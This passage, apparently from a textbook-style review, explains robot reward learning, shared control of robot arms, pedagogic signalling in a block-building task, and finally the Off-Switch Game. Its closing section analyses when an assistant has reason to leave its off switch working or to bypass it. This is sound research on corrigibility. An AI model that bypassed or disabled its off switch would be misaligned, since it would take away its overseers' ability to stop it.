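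Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach three features in a simulator, because the pandemic prevented tests on the real arm. The learned features were much better than random ones and not significantly worse than those taught by experts (p = 0.0964). Even with these features, the method learned more accurate rewards than the network trained on expert demonstrations. But the participants taught only the features, and experts supplied the pushes that set the weights. All the participants had a technical background, and the researchers had told them which feature to teach. A person who stops the arm because something feels wrong may not know which feature is missing. The researchers also expect abstract features, such as comfort, to be hard to teach by moving an arm.

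The robot asks for traces, which can teach it a missing feature, only when its confidence is low. When a correction meant to keep the arm away from the person's body looks like one meant to keep it away from the laptop, the robot's confidence is high, so it never asks for the traces that would correct its mistake.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer version of this work (2022), avoids that trigger when the robot learns from demonstrations. The person teaches each feature separately before showing the robot how to combine them. This works for features the person thinks of in advance.

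However, feature traces may not be the best use of a person's time. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) proposes a method that combines several kinds of input. Whenever a feature was missing in tests on a real arm, this method outperformed both a robot with fixed features and one that learned from feature traces, even though the latter received ten traces for each missing feature. The tests used a simulated person who knew the correct reward and gave input to match it, so they don't show which method suits people who are clumsy or unsure what they want.

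*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses features that the robot can measure but that people have not demonstrated clearly. The method looks for these features in the variation between demonstrations. If a person always keeps the cup upright but passes the laptop at very different distances, the robot learns that the cup's angle matters but not whether the distance to the laptop does. The person may not care about the distance, or may have found it hard to control the arm near the laptop. The robot names the feature it is unsure about in ordinary language and asks for demonstrations that address it. This method recovered the reward significantly better than asking at random or passively collecting more demonstrations.

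*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses how the robot should resolve such uncertainty once it has found it. The method assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, which may come from a designer, from learning or from a large language model given a description of the task. A language model might well include distance from people before anyone has to push the arm away. It is less likely to include a reason specific to one household, such as a loose table leg on the side where the robot sets down the cup.

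## Shared control of an arm when the robot guesses the wrong goal

In shared control, also called shared autonomy, the person steers the arm the whole time, for example with a joystick, and the robot adds its own movement to each command. The arm with the cup, by contrast, moved on its own, and the person pushed it only when it did something wrong. The added movement helps because joysticks are often imprecise and control fewer kinds of movement than the arm can make, so picking up a glass by joystick alone is slow and sometimes impossible.

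To help, the robot has to work out which object the person wants, which roboticists call the goal. The reward function is simple. It rewards moving the hand to the goal, and the only unknown is which object that is. A robot that guesses the wrong goal pulls the hand towards something the person doesn't want. In some designs, it then treats the hand's new position as evidence that the guess was right.

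### Blending two commands

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, update the robot's belief about the goal with Bayes' rule. With g for the goal, x for the hand's position and u for the person's command, the belief after t commands is proportional to

P(g) · P(u₁ | x₁, g) · P(u₂ | x₂, g) · … · P(uₜ | xₜ, g)

The probability of each command comes from the noisily rational model.

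The robot then mixes its own command with the person's. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, call this policy blending:

movement of the arm = (1 − α) · person's command + α · robot's command

The blending weight α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Dragan and Srinivasa show that many older methods fit this formula, including robots that take over the last part of a grasp. They propose that α should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction. That confidence can be the probability of the predicted goal, or it can depend on how close the hand is to it:

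c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

The distance to the predicted goal is d, and confidence is zero when d is greater than D. A timid robot keeps α low even when its confidence is high, while an aggressive one may set α high even when its confidence is low. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, a review by Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), gives the same formula and notes that higher confidence typically leads to more help.

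*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that blending a safe command from the person with a safe command from the robot can produce an unsafe path. If the person steers left round a vase and the robot steers right, the averaged path may go straight into it.

### How one slip of the joystick can grow

Suppose a cup is 40 cm to the left of the hand and a bottle is 40 cm to its right. The person wants the bottle. The robot assumes that 80% of a person's commands steer towards the object they want, so each command multiplies the odds in favour of the object it steers towards by 4. The robot sets α to the difference between the two objects' probabilities. The person and the robot each command a movement of 1 cm per step. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published source.

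The person's first command goes left by accident, and the next three go right. One robot takes the direction in which the hand moves as its evidence, and the other takes the direction in which the person steers:

| Step | Person steers | Hand's movement as evidence: movement | Probability of cup | Person's command as evidence: movement | Probability of cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 cm left | 80% | 1 cm left | 80% |
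| 2 | Right | 0.2 cm left | 94% | 0.2 cm left | 50% |
| 3 | Right | 0.8 cm left | 98% | 1 cm right | 20% |
| 4 | Right | 0.9 cm left | 99.6% | 1 cm right | 6% |

In the second step, both robots pull towards the cup with a weight of 0.6 against the person's 0.4, so the hand moves left although the person is steering right. The robot that watches the hand counts this movement as more evidence for the cup. It then pulls harder, and after three correct commands in a row from the person, it is almost certain of the wrong object. The robot that watches the joystick is back to even odds after one correct command.

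If α depends on distance, the error can also grow because the robot helps more as the hand approaches the predicted goal. With D at 30 cm and α equal to c, the robot's share exceeds one half once the hand is within 15 cm of the cup. If the two commands have equal speed, the person then can't move the hand farther from the cup while the robot still predicts the cup. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, unless the robot is adversarial, the person can always find a command that gets the arm out of a standstill, but the arm can still drift to the wrong object.

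### Which designs create the loop

Javdani and colleagues describe this loop as positive feedback, in which the robot makes itself more confident about goals it already considers likely. They trace it to a common shortcut. Many prediction methods look only at where the hand started and where it is now, which saves computation. In the version that Dragan and Srinivasa derive, with the same cost function for every goal, the score of a goal is proportional to

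P(g) · exp(cost from start to g − cost from current position to g)

In the example above, suppose the hand is now 10 cm left of its starting point, and the cost is the distance in decimetres. The cup's score is then e² (about 7.4) times the bottle's. The calculation gives the same result whether the person steered the hand there or the robot pulled it.

Whether the shortcut causes a loop depends partly on the controls. In their study, Dragan and Srinivasa tracked the person's body and used the person's arm position as the input, so the robot's help did not move the input directly. With a joystick, the robot has to convert each velocity command into a position. If it starts from the robot arm's current position, the result includes all the help the robot has already given.

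Javdani and colleagues avoid the loop by scoring each command at the position where the person gave it and leaving the robot's own actions out of the score. The hand's position still matters, because steering left means something different once the hand has passed the cup, but the robot does not count reaching that position as evidence of the person's goal. This protects against a wrong guess only if the prior is weak enough for the person's commands to correct it. With the numbers above, a robot that began 99.9% sure of the cup would need five correct commands to change its prediction. A later case covers a robot whose prior its partner cannot overturn.

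A subtler loop can remain, because the person reacts to the robot's help. Suppose the person wants a glass that stands between the cup and the bottle. If the robot pulls left towards the cup, the person has to steer right to stay on course, and the robot may conclude that they want the bottle. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people do not adapt to the help. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) lists the closed loop between prediction and user behaviour among the challenges of shared control in its abstract.

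Showing the person what the robot has guessed would help. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, convey the guess through the feel of the arm. When the robot's confidence is low, the arm resists least in the direction the robot predicts. When its confidence is high, the arm guides the person that way. This improved performance and agreement between person and robot in user studies covering three scenarios. Agreement may have improved because the robot understood the person sooner or because the person gave way. If people give way to a wrong guess, even a robot that scores only their commands will collect misleading evidence.

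### Helping with all the likely goals

A robot that helps only with the most probable goal has to choose between doing little while it is unsure and risking a strong pull in the wrong direction. Javdani and colleagues instead plan over the whole belief. For each goal, their robot calculates Q_g, the expected cost of taking an action a now and then acting optimally for that goal. It weights these costs by the belief b:

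Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, a, u)

The robot favours actions that lower this total. The cost also includes a penalty for departing from the person's command. Researchers call this method hindsight optimisation, or QMDP, because the robot plans as if it will know the goal from the next step on. They use this approximation because finding the exact best plan under uncertainty is generally intractable.

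The benefit is clearest when several goals call for the same movement. Suppose the cup and the bottle are both ahead of the hand, one 45 degrees to the left and the other 45 degrees to the right. If the robot considers both goals equally likely, the sideways pulls cancel, but the forward pulls add up to about 71% of full speed in this simple case. This calculation leaves out the person's command and does not come from the paper. The person might not need to steer forward much and could concentrate on choosing between left and right. A blending robot with a confidence of zero would not provide this forward help.

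Planning over the belief doesn't protect the person from a wrong belief. If the robot is 80% sure of the cup when the person wants the bottle, hindsight optimisation still pulls left at 42% of full speed. A robot that gave full help to the most probable goal would pull left at 71%, and one that set α to the difference between the probabilities would pull left at 42%. In this example, a cautious blending weight limits the sideways error as much as planning over the whole belief does. Planning over the whole belief adds only forward help, which is useful for either object.

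### Faster grasps and a preference for less help

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with blending in a study of 10 people who had experience in robotics. Participants steered an arm with two joysticks and picked up a canteen, a block and a cup with each method. Both methods used the same goal predictions, so the study tested how the robot acted on them. The blending robot based its confidence on distance, so it gave no help at the start of a grasp, whereas hindsight optimisation helped immediately.

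People finished faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending (p = 0.006) and used less joystick input (p = 0.021). It saved more time in trials that took longer with blending. But when asked on a 7-point scale whether they would like to use each system, participants gave blending 4.90 and hindsight optimisation 4.10. Their average preference was 2.90 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation). Neither of these preference results was statistically significant, but with only 10 participants, the study could have missed a real difference.

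Participants' comments partly explain why the faster method didn't win them over. They felt more in control with blending, and one complained that the robot using hindsight optimisation seemed to have a mind of its own. Some of those who preferred blending had often steered against the help from hindsight optimisation, sometimes even in directions where the robot would have given the same help had it known the true goal. The robot therefore seems to have reached for objects in a different way than they wanted, and better goal prediction would not fix that. Others let the robot do most of the work and steered only to correct it. One participant said they disliked the robot's help at first but slightly preferred it once they learned how the robot behaved.

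In Dragan and Srinivasa's study of when people want strong help, eight people used their own arm movements to control a robot arm and grasp the farther of two objects. A robot that simply predicted the nearest object could easily choose the wrong one. According to *Assistive Teleoperation*, people preferred timid help when the robot predicted the wrong goal and aggressive help when the task was very hard to do unaided. On easy tasks they disagreed, because some valued the small gain in speed and others wanted to stay in control. This may explain why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether people like autonomous help. Designers still face a difficult case when the task is hard and the robot is also likely to be wrong.

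### Moving the robot to find out the goal

Hindsight optimisation gives no value to actions that would reveal the goal, because it assumes the goal will be known at the next step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that moving directly leaves the goal unclear, and the robot then goes to the wrong object half the time, which adds 20 cm of travel. That is an average of 10 cm extra. A 1 cm detour would avoid this by making the person's next command settle which object is the goal. Hindsight optimisation counts the length of the detour but not the travel it saves, so it takes the direct path. A robot planning properly over its belief about the goal would take the detour, for the same reason that a question can be worth asking in the office game.

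Javdani and colleagues consider this drawback acceptable in shared control. The person steers continuously, so the robot gets information without special effort, and people may find it frustrating when a robot keeps testing them. The assumption that steering will provide enough information is weaker when the person gives few commands, or when every likely goal requires the same commands for a long time.

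Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, study tasks of the second kind. Someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both mix batter, so watching them mix reveals nothing about which they are making. Once the batter is ready, one reaches for a pan and the other for a muffin tin. Ghose and colleagues call such a state a critical decision point. They measure how informative a state is by adding up the differences between the actions they would expect under each pair of goals:

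M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ(action | s), πⱼ(action | s))

The sum runs over all pairs of goals i and j, πᵢ is the probability distribution over the person's next action under goal i, and D measures how far apart two such distributions are. A robot that helps mix the batter brings the person sooner to the choice that reveals their goal. The planner evaluates sequences of future moves by both partners and balances progress on the task against expected information gain.

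The method inferred goals earlier and more accurately than the baselines in a cooperative cooking task with up to 30 meals and in a game of hide-and-seek. In the cooking task, one baseline chose actions only to gain information and made many moves that didn't fit the person's real goal. Another inferred goals from the person's actions, but steps that recipes share, such as mixing batter, left it uncertain among too many recipes. Ghose and colleagues also demonstrated the method on real robots.

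The robot needs a list of possible goals and of ways a person might pursue each one, and it assumes that the person doesn't change goals midway. If what the person is actually doing isn't on the list, the robot can become sure of a wrong explanation, like the robot whose owner was watering a plant. The tasks were also turn-based, whereas in shared control, an arm that moved the hand aside to see how the person would respond would interfere with their steering. Participants in the joystick study disliked much milder interventions.

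### Setting the amount of help from the whole belief

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) returns to blending. Its system, BRACE, learns to set the blending weight from the current state, the probability of every goal, and surrounding constraints such as nearby obstacles. Like Javdani and colleagues' method, BRACE scores the person's commands at each position, so it doesn't directly count its own help as evidence of the person's goal.

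Farhadi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the best amount of help falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as the constraints become tighter. The theorem describes cases in which the robot's help becomes more useful as it becomes more certain of the goal. But when the cup and the bottle are both ahead, moving forward helps equally with either, so uncertainty is no reason to help less.

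Another theorem in the paper concerns the advantage of using the whole belief over relying on the most probable goal, but its formula compares the belief-based choice with the choices of a robot that already knows the goal. It therefore measures how much worse the outcome is because the robot is still uncertain. The advantage over relying on the most probable goal has a simpler explanation: a weight chosen to maximise the average outcome over the belief cannot have a worse average, under that belief, than one chosen for the most probable goal. Like the theorem about acting on the mean, this argument takes the belief as given.

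The tests included a cursor task with people, simulated arm movement, and picking and placing objects among obstacles when the goal was ambiguous. Farhadi and colleagues report these improvements:

| Comparison | Reported improvement |
|---|---|
| Previous methods | 6.3% in success rate, 41% in path efficiency |
| Unassisted control | 36.3% in success rate, 87% in path efficiency |
| Separate inference and help, high goal uncertainty | 23% in completion time |
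| Complex tasks with several targets | 13.1% in success rate |

The previous methods were IDA, which intervenes when it estimates that an expert's action is better than the person's, and a deep Q-learning system that has no explicit model of the person's goal. Neither gives its controller a full belief over goals, and the baselines did not include hindsight optimisation. The comparison with separate inference and help is therefore more informative about BRACE's main idea than the headline figures.

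BRACE also trains its belief and its rule for helping together, using simulated people, and adjusts the belief to improve performance on the task. This may lead to better help without making the belief's probabilities accurate, and there is less reason to rely on the belief with a person who steers differently from the simulated people.

### Confident about the goal but unable to reach it

A robot can identify the right object and still give harmful help if it is bad at picking that object up. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, address this by giving the robot two kinds of confidence. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, estimates the probability α that the person wants the task the robot is currently helping with. A second model generates the robot's movements, and the system samples several possible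 movements from it. If they agree and are smooth, the capability confidence β is high. The robot's share of control is

σ(κ · (α · β − τ) − δ)

Here σ is a curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, κ and τ set how quickly and where the share rises, and δ runs from 0 when the person and the robot move in the same direction to 1 when they move in opposite directions. The paper sets κ to 5 and τ to 0.4. Suppose the robot is 95% sure of the task, its capability confidence is 0.2, and δ is 0.5. It then gets about 17% of the control. With the intent-only rule, which leaves out β, it would get 90%. (These two figures, like the trial counts below, are not from the paper.)

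Twelve people used a small arm to move and stack objects, with 48 trials per method. Half the trials were outside the conditions the robot was trained in. The capability-aware robot succeeded in 92% of its trials. People steering without help succeeded in 83%, far more than the 44% with the intent-only robot, which based its help only on confidence about the person's goal. A fixed equal blend succeeded in 10%.

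The gain over unaided steering is less certain. There were 44 successes instead of 40, and every participant did the unaided trials first, so practice may explain some or all of the gain. Practice is a less likely explanation for the large difference from the intent-only robot, because the order of the three assisted methods varied between participants.

The capability measure can't detect a robot that makes the same mistake every time, since its sampled movements would all agree. It also doesn't directly check whether the robot is pursuing the right goal. The vision-language model infers the task from recent camera images and the robot's state, both of which reflect movements the robot has helped to make. The robot's own help could therefore count as evidence for its guess, though Du and colleagues filter the predictions over time to prevent sudden changes. The disagreement term gives the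 person some protection, but not much when the robot is confident. With both confidences at 1, the robot has 95% of the control if the person agrees with it and 88% if the person steers in exactly the opposite direction.

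## A block-building robot that its partner cannot correct

In shared control, a person can usually overcome a robot's wrong guess by steering the right way for long enough. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study a building task in which the person has only one move left. If the robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move she makes will change what it builds. They propose a robot that treats her move as a deliberate signal. This remedy is disputed because such a robot can do worse than one using ordinary IRL when people aren't signalling.

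### One move left

The person and the robot take turns placing four blocks, and only the person knows which of two shapes she wants. The shape has to stand upright, but she doesn't care where it stands or which way it faces, so all placements at the side count as the same move. The robot can't tell from her first block which shape she wants, because both shapes begin with a single block. It then puts a second block on top of hers.

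The wide shape now needs two blocks at the side. The L needs one block at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the last. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect block loses 1:

| Person's block | Robot's block | Reward if she wants the wide shape | Reward if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
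| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

The ordinary robot assumes that she builds like an expert working alone. An expert who wants the wide shape has to place a block at the side. One who wants the L can place the two remaining blocks in either order, so the noisily rational model gives each order a probability of one half. Let b be the robot's prior probability of the wide shape. If the robot assumes an almost perfectly rational person, Bayes' rule gives

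P(wide | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the most the robot can learn from a side placement. If it assumes the person is less rational, the posterior is lower, because someone who wants the wide shape might put a block on top by mistake. Assuming more rationality doesn't raise it either, since even a perfect builder of the L starts at the side half the time. A side placement can therefore at most double the odds of the wide shape.

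When b is 0.2, the person's side block raises the odds that she wants the wide shape from 1:4 to 1:2, which is a posterior probability of 1/3. The robot would then earn an average of 0.67 points by adding a block at the side and 1.33 by adding one on top, so it puts the last block on top and completes the L. If the person had put her block on top instead, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the L and would have added the side block. The robot therefore builds the L in both cases whenever b is below 1/3, and a person who wants the wide shape earns 0 points instead of a possible 2.

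This failure can happen even when the robot's model is correct and the person acts exactly as it predicts. If one person in five wants the wide shape, the L is the robot's best guess. The failure occurs because a person who wants the wide shape has no way to overrule that guess.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also derive the ceiling for other tasks. Suppose the person's goal has k equally good moves, and all of them are among the m equally good moves for some other goal. When the robot sees her make one of the k moves, the odds of her goal against the other are multiplied by at most m/k. In the block task, m is 2 and k is 1. If the two goals share the same best moves, the odds don't change, which is what happened with the first block.

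The trap also depends on the person's limited options. She can't speak, remove a block or hold the robot back. The analysis also leaves out odd moves, such as placing a block far away, because they are very unlikely under either goal. A stop command would give her another way out, as discussed in the next case.

### Reading the move as a signal

The remedy develops an idea that *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) tested in a simulated kitchen. A person acts pedagogically when she considers what the robot will learn from her actions, as the teacher in the office game did. A robot interprets her actions pragmatically when it expects her to do this.

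In the kitchen, a person wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad, and she can't or won't tell it otherwise. Both dishes need tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot using ordinary IRL fails to work out that she wants soup. Given the same actions, the pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad, and knew what the robot believed, would have preferred to add the spinach, so it takes her waiting as a sign that she wants soup.

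With four recipes, the pragmatic robot and a fairly rational simulated person cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% under ordinary IRL. When the person was very erratic, the figures were 29% and 24%. But the pragmatic robot's partner considered the robot's beliefs, while the ordinary robot's partner ignored them. The comparison therefore shows the gain from changing both the robot and the person. It doesn't show how a pragmatic robot would perform with a person who isn't signalling.

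To apply the idea to the blocks, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot reason through four levels:

- **H0** is a person who builds as if she were alone.
- **R1** is the ordinary robot, which assumes that the person is H0. It usually chooses the better block but sometimes makes mistakes, at a rate set by its own rationality coefficient.
- **H2** is a person who predicts how R1 would respond to each of her moves and chooses accordingly.
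- **R3** is the robot that actually acts. It assumes that the person is H2.

The following figures use the paper's formulas with b at 0.2 and R1's coefficient at 1, but they don't appear in the paper. After a side placement, R1 adds another side block with a probability of 34%. After a top placement, it adds a side block with a probability of 88%. H2 therefore expects these rewards:

| She wants | If she places at the side | If she places on top |
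|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the L used to be indifferent between the two moves, but now she prefers the top because a side block would make R1 more likely to add the wrong piece. If she always takes the better move, only someone who wants the wide shape places a block at the side. R3 can then conclude from a side block that its partner wants the wide shape, however unlikely it thought this was before, and the pair earns the full 2 points.

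The signal depends on R1 making mistakes. If R1 never made any, it would build the L after either move, and H2 would have no reason to prefer one move to the other under either goal. With b below 1/3, the advantage of signalling shrinks exponentially as R1's coefficient grows. When R1's coefficient is 1, a side placement changes what R3 builds only if R3 assumes a coefficient of at least about 2.7 for the person. When R1's coefficient is 10, that threshold rises to about 545 (again, these thresholds are not from the paper), and the person would be choosing her move for a gain of 0.0025 points. If R1 acts at random, there is no usable signal either, because someone who wants the L has no reason to avoid the side.

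Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this difficulty by assuming that the person is perfectly rational while R1 still makes some mistakes. She then always chooses the better option, however small its advantage. Their block-building results are calculations of what each robot would believe under various priors and degrees of rationality, so they can't show whether people notice such small advantages.

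### When one move settles the goal

One move is enough to settle the goal at no cost if the task meets two conditions:

- No move is a best choice for H2 under more than one goal.
- For every goal, H2's best moves still allow the pair to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such tasks action-separable and prove that H2 and R3 together do as well on them as any pair could. This is because no pair can earn more than a pair in which both know the goal, and H2 and R3 earn exactly that much. Checking the conditions takes a number of steps proportional to the number of goals times the number of moves each player has, so a robot can do it while working. Finding the best plan in an assistance game usually takes far more computation.

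Both conditions are easy to break. A third target shape would break the first condition if the person still had only two moves, because no two goals can share a signalling move. The paper leaves tasks with partial signals to future work. The office game breaks the second condition, since the person with θ at 0.49 gave up 0.02 units by making one of each item.

*One Step to Alignment*, Lazarski's (2026) undergraduate thesis at Princeton, describes the resulting robot as "corrigible by design". Here, "corrigible" means that the person can get whichever shape she wants, whatever the robot believed at the start, provided she uses the signal it expects.

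She may not know that signal. As in the earlier lava example, a signal works only if both players share a convention. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on whichever convention stands out, such as pressing a blue button to ask for a blue object. Economists call such a convention a focal point. In the block task, the convention comes from how an expert would build alone. But a person who wants the L might think a side block shows it best, because the three blocks would then already form a small L. R3 would then build the wide shape.

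### People who are not signalling

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which assumption is safer when a robot doesn't know whether a person is signalling. In their example, a person crosses a park while a robot tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who isn't signalling is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, and a person who is signalling always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement. The ordinary robot becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden, by the same formula as in the block task. The signal-reading robot becomes certain of it, even if she just happened to take the pavement.

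They prove that one mismatch is never better than the other. A signal-reading robot with a person who isn't signalling earns at most as much as an ordinary robot with a person who is. The proof holds for any game in which both players receive the same reward, and it has three steps:

1. With a signalling person, the signal-reading robot does at least as well as the ordinary one, because it is the best reply to her.
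2. With the ordinary robot, a signalling person does at least as well as one who isn't signalling, because she signals only to improve the result.
3. With a person who isn't signalling, the ordinary robot does at least as well as the signal-reading one, because it is the best reply to her.

The person doesn't have to signal perfectly for this to hold. It is enough that her attempts to signal don't make the result worse.

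The theorem doesn't determine which robot a designer should build, because that depends on how many people signal, how much the signal-reading robot gains with them and how much it loses with everyone else. Milli and Dragan therefore also tested both robots on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a penalty of 2 points per tile, which made eight possible reward functions. One group earned a bonus only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would also earn a bonus for the learner's points. This second group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

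The signal-reading robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the ordinary robot did with people who were, as the theorem predicts. When both robots learned from teachers, the signal-reading robot also did slightly worse, though not significantly. This was surprising because it used a model of teaching from cognitive science, with parameters already chosen to match these demonstrations.

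One possible reason is that many of the teachers didn't teach as the model expected. The teaching model described only 70.0% of them better than the ordinary model did, whereas the ordinary model better described 89.7% of the other group. Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest didn't. The signal-reading robot identified the right reward function 90% of the time, and the ordinary robot was hardly affected. The signal-reading robot would still have beaten the ordinary one at that rate, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified, and the ordinary robot coped with these departures better.

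### A better prediction and a worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried to fix the problem by giving the robot a more accurate model of the teachers, a mixture of the ordinary and teaching models. The mixture predicted people's actions far better than either model alone, but the robot that used it inferred the reward no more accurately.

The paper gives a small example of why better predictions may not lead to better inferences. It has two types of people and three possible actions. Only the first type takes the first action, only the second type takes the third, and both types sometimes take the middle one. One model matches how often each type takes each action. The other has the second type taking the middle action too often and the third too rarely. This second model predicts the nine observed actions much worse, but it gives a higher probability to the correct types for all nine together,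 about 0.15 compared with 0.125 for the first model (recalculated here from the example's tables).

The worse human model leads to better inferences because the robot's prior is also wrong. The robot assumes that the two types are equally common, but the second type accounts for six of the nine observations. The worse model exaggerates how often the second type takes the middle action, which happens to cancel this error. A designer who improved the human model but left the prior alone would make the robot's inferences worse.

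### The two robots in the block task

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that signal-reading robots react more to people's cues and give people more control over the result, whether or not the robot's model of the person is accurate. The block task is simple enough to test this claim. The calculations in this subsection use the paper's rewards but don't come from a published source. They assume that one person in five wants the wide shape, that the robot knows this, and that a person who isn't signalling chooses between equally good moves with equal probability.

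The ordinary robot always builds the L. Four in five people want it, so the average reward is 0.8 · 2 = 1.6, whether or not the person signals.

The signal-reading robot builds the wide shape after a side placement and the L after a top placement. When people signal, they always get the shape they want and average 2. When they don't, those who want the wide shape still get it, but those who want the L start at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the wrong shape. People who don't signal therefore average 1. The overall average is 0.2 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 1.2.

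These results fit the theorem's ranking, but the theorem alone couldn't show that the possible gain and the possible loss are the same size here, at 0.4 each. The signal-reading robot is therefore the better choice if more than half of people signal. That share depends heavily on the prior:

| Share who want the wide shape | Ordinary robot | Signal-reading robot, people not signalling | Signal-reading robot, people signalling | Share of people who must signal for the robots to tie |
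|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 1.05 | 2 | 89% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2 | 50% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2 | 14% |

When the wide shape occurs at least a third of the time, the two robots build the same shapes. Below one third, the rarer the wide shape is, the more the signal-reading robot risks on a single block.

If the percentages from the grid experiment applied to the blocks, and people always signalled when the teaching model fit them better, the signal-reading robot would average 1.76 with people who were trying to teach and 1.28 with people who weren't. The ordinary robot would average 1.6 with both groups. These assumptions favour the signal-reading robot, which did no better with the real teachers in the grid experiment.

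The averages don't show who bears the loss. With the ordinary robot, it falls entirely on people who want the wide shape, and they can't avoid it. The people who lose with the signal-reading robot want the L but happened to start at the side. They could have had the L by starting on top, and may learn to do so after one failure. This supports the claim about control, especially if the same person uses the robot often.

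In this task, the person gains control because the signal-reading robot's move has become predictable, which is a more accurate explanation than saying that the robot reacts more to her cues. The robot puts its last block at the side no matter what she does, which completes the wide shape if she placed her block at the side and the L if she placed it on top. A machine with no beliefs that always added a side block would do exactly as well. The ordinary robot does react to her move, but by placing whichever block completes the L.

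### Whether people signal, and whether to ask

The comparison depends on how often people signal when nobody has told them to teach. Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *Help me help you*, looked for such signals in an online game that 80 pairs of people played for ten rounds each. One player had one of 48 possible secret goals, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C, and the other player, the helper, could move a block or pass.

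The researchers counted how many of these goals each useful first move would have served. In one layout, moving a blue block straight into room C fitted six goals, while first uncovering another blue block fitted 12, although both brought the player one step closer to finishing. The players' useful first moves ruled out significantly more goals than randomly chosen useful moves would have. People therefore seem to favour informative moves to some extent, at least with a human partner. But this is an average tendency, and the robot in the block task can be certain only if nearly everyone who wants the L avoids the side.

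The helpers didn't treat the first move as conclusive either. They passed on more than 40% of their first turns and made more useful moves later. The robot in the block task can't pass. If it could, a person who wanted the wide shape could place the last block herself.

Asking the person would also resolve the problem, but only the ordinary robot has a reason to ask. After a side placement, it gives the wide shape a probability of 1/3, so it can calculate that an answer is worth up to 0.67 points. The signal-reading robot is certain, so it assigns no value to an answer. Suppose each question deducts 0.2 points and the ordinary robot asks after every side placement. It would then average 1.88 points with people who aren't signalling and 1.96 with people who are (this is also an unpublished calculation). The signal-reading robot averages 1.2 with the first group and 2 with the second.

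To benefit from this, a system has to ask the right people. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested three large language models from 2025 on written building instructions from two simulated speakers. Both speakers sometimes left out the colour or number of blocks. One did so only when the builder could safely assume that the missing detail matched the previous structure. For the other, this assumption was wrong in eight of the 12 instructions with a missing detail. After each attempt, the models saw the structure the speaker had wanted.

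When asked to rate their confidence, all three models gave lower ratings to the unreliable speaker's incomplete instructions. In a further experiment, they could ask a question instead of guessing. A correct structure earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 10, and each question took away 5. Asking therefore gives a higher expected score than guessing whenever the chance of guessing right is below 75%. This threshold isn't in the paper, but it follows from the rules. The best strategy is to ask the unreliable speaker about every missing detail and never ask the other speaker. Bila and colleagues found that the models instead either asked too many questions regardless of the speaker or guessed when they should have asked.

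## An assistant that may overrule the off switch

The person in the block task had no way to stop the robot. An off switch would let her stop it, but only if the robot leaves the switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a robot has a reason to leave it working as long as the robot is unsure what the person wants and expects her to choose well. A robot that has become sure of a wrong reward may lose this reason when she most needs the switch.

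### Act, switch off or ask

The robot is considering a single action, such as selling its owner's old sofa. The action is worth U to her, which may be positive or negative. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the switch, for a reward of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a reward of 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. She then either allows it, for U, or presses the switch, for 0.

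If π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, then waiting beats the better of the other two options by

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's belief. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting then keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0, so Δ cannot be negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad, even if it is fairly confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the value of information, which also made some questions worth asking in the office game.

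The robot has to treat her decision as evidence about U. If it regarded a press of the switch as random, waiting would never be better than both of the other options.

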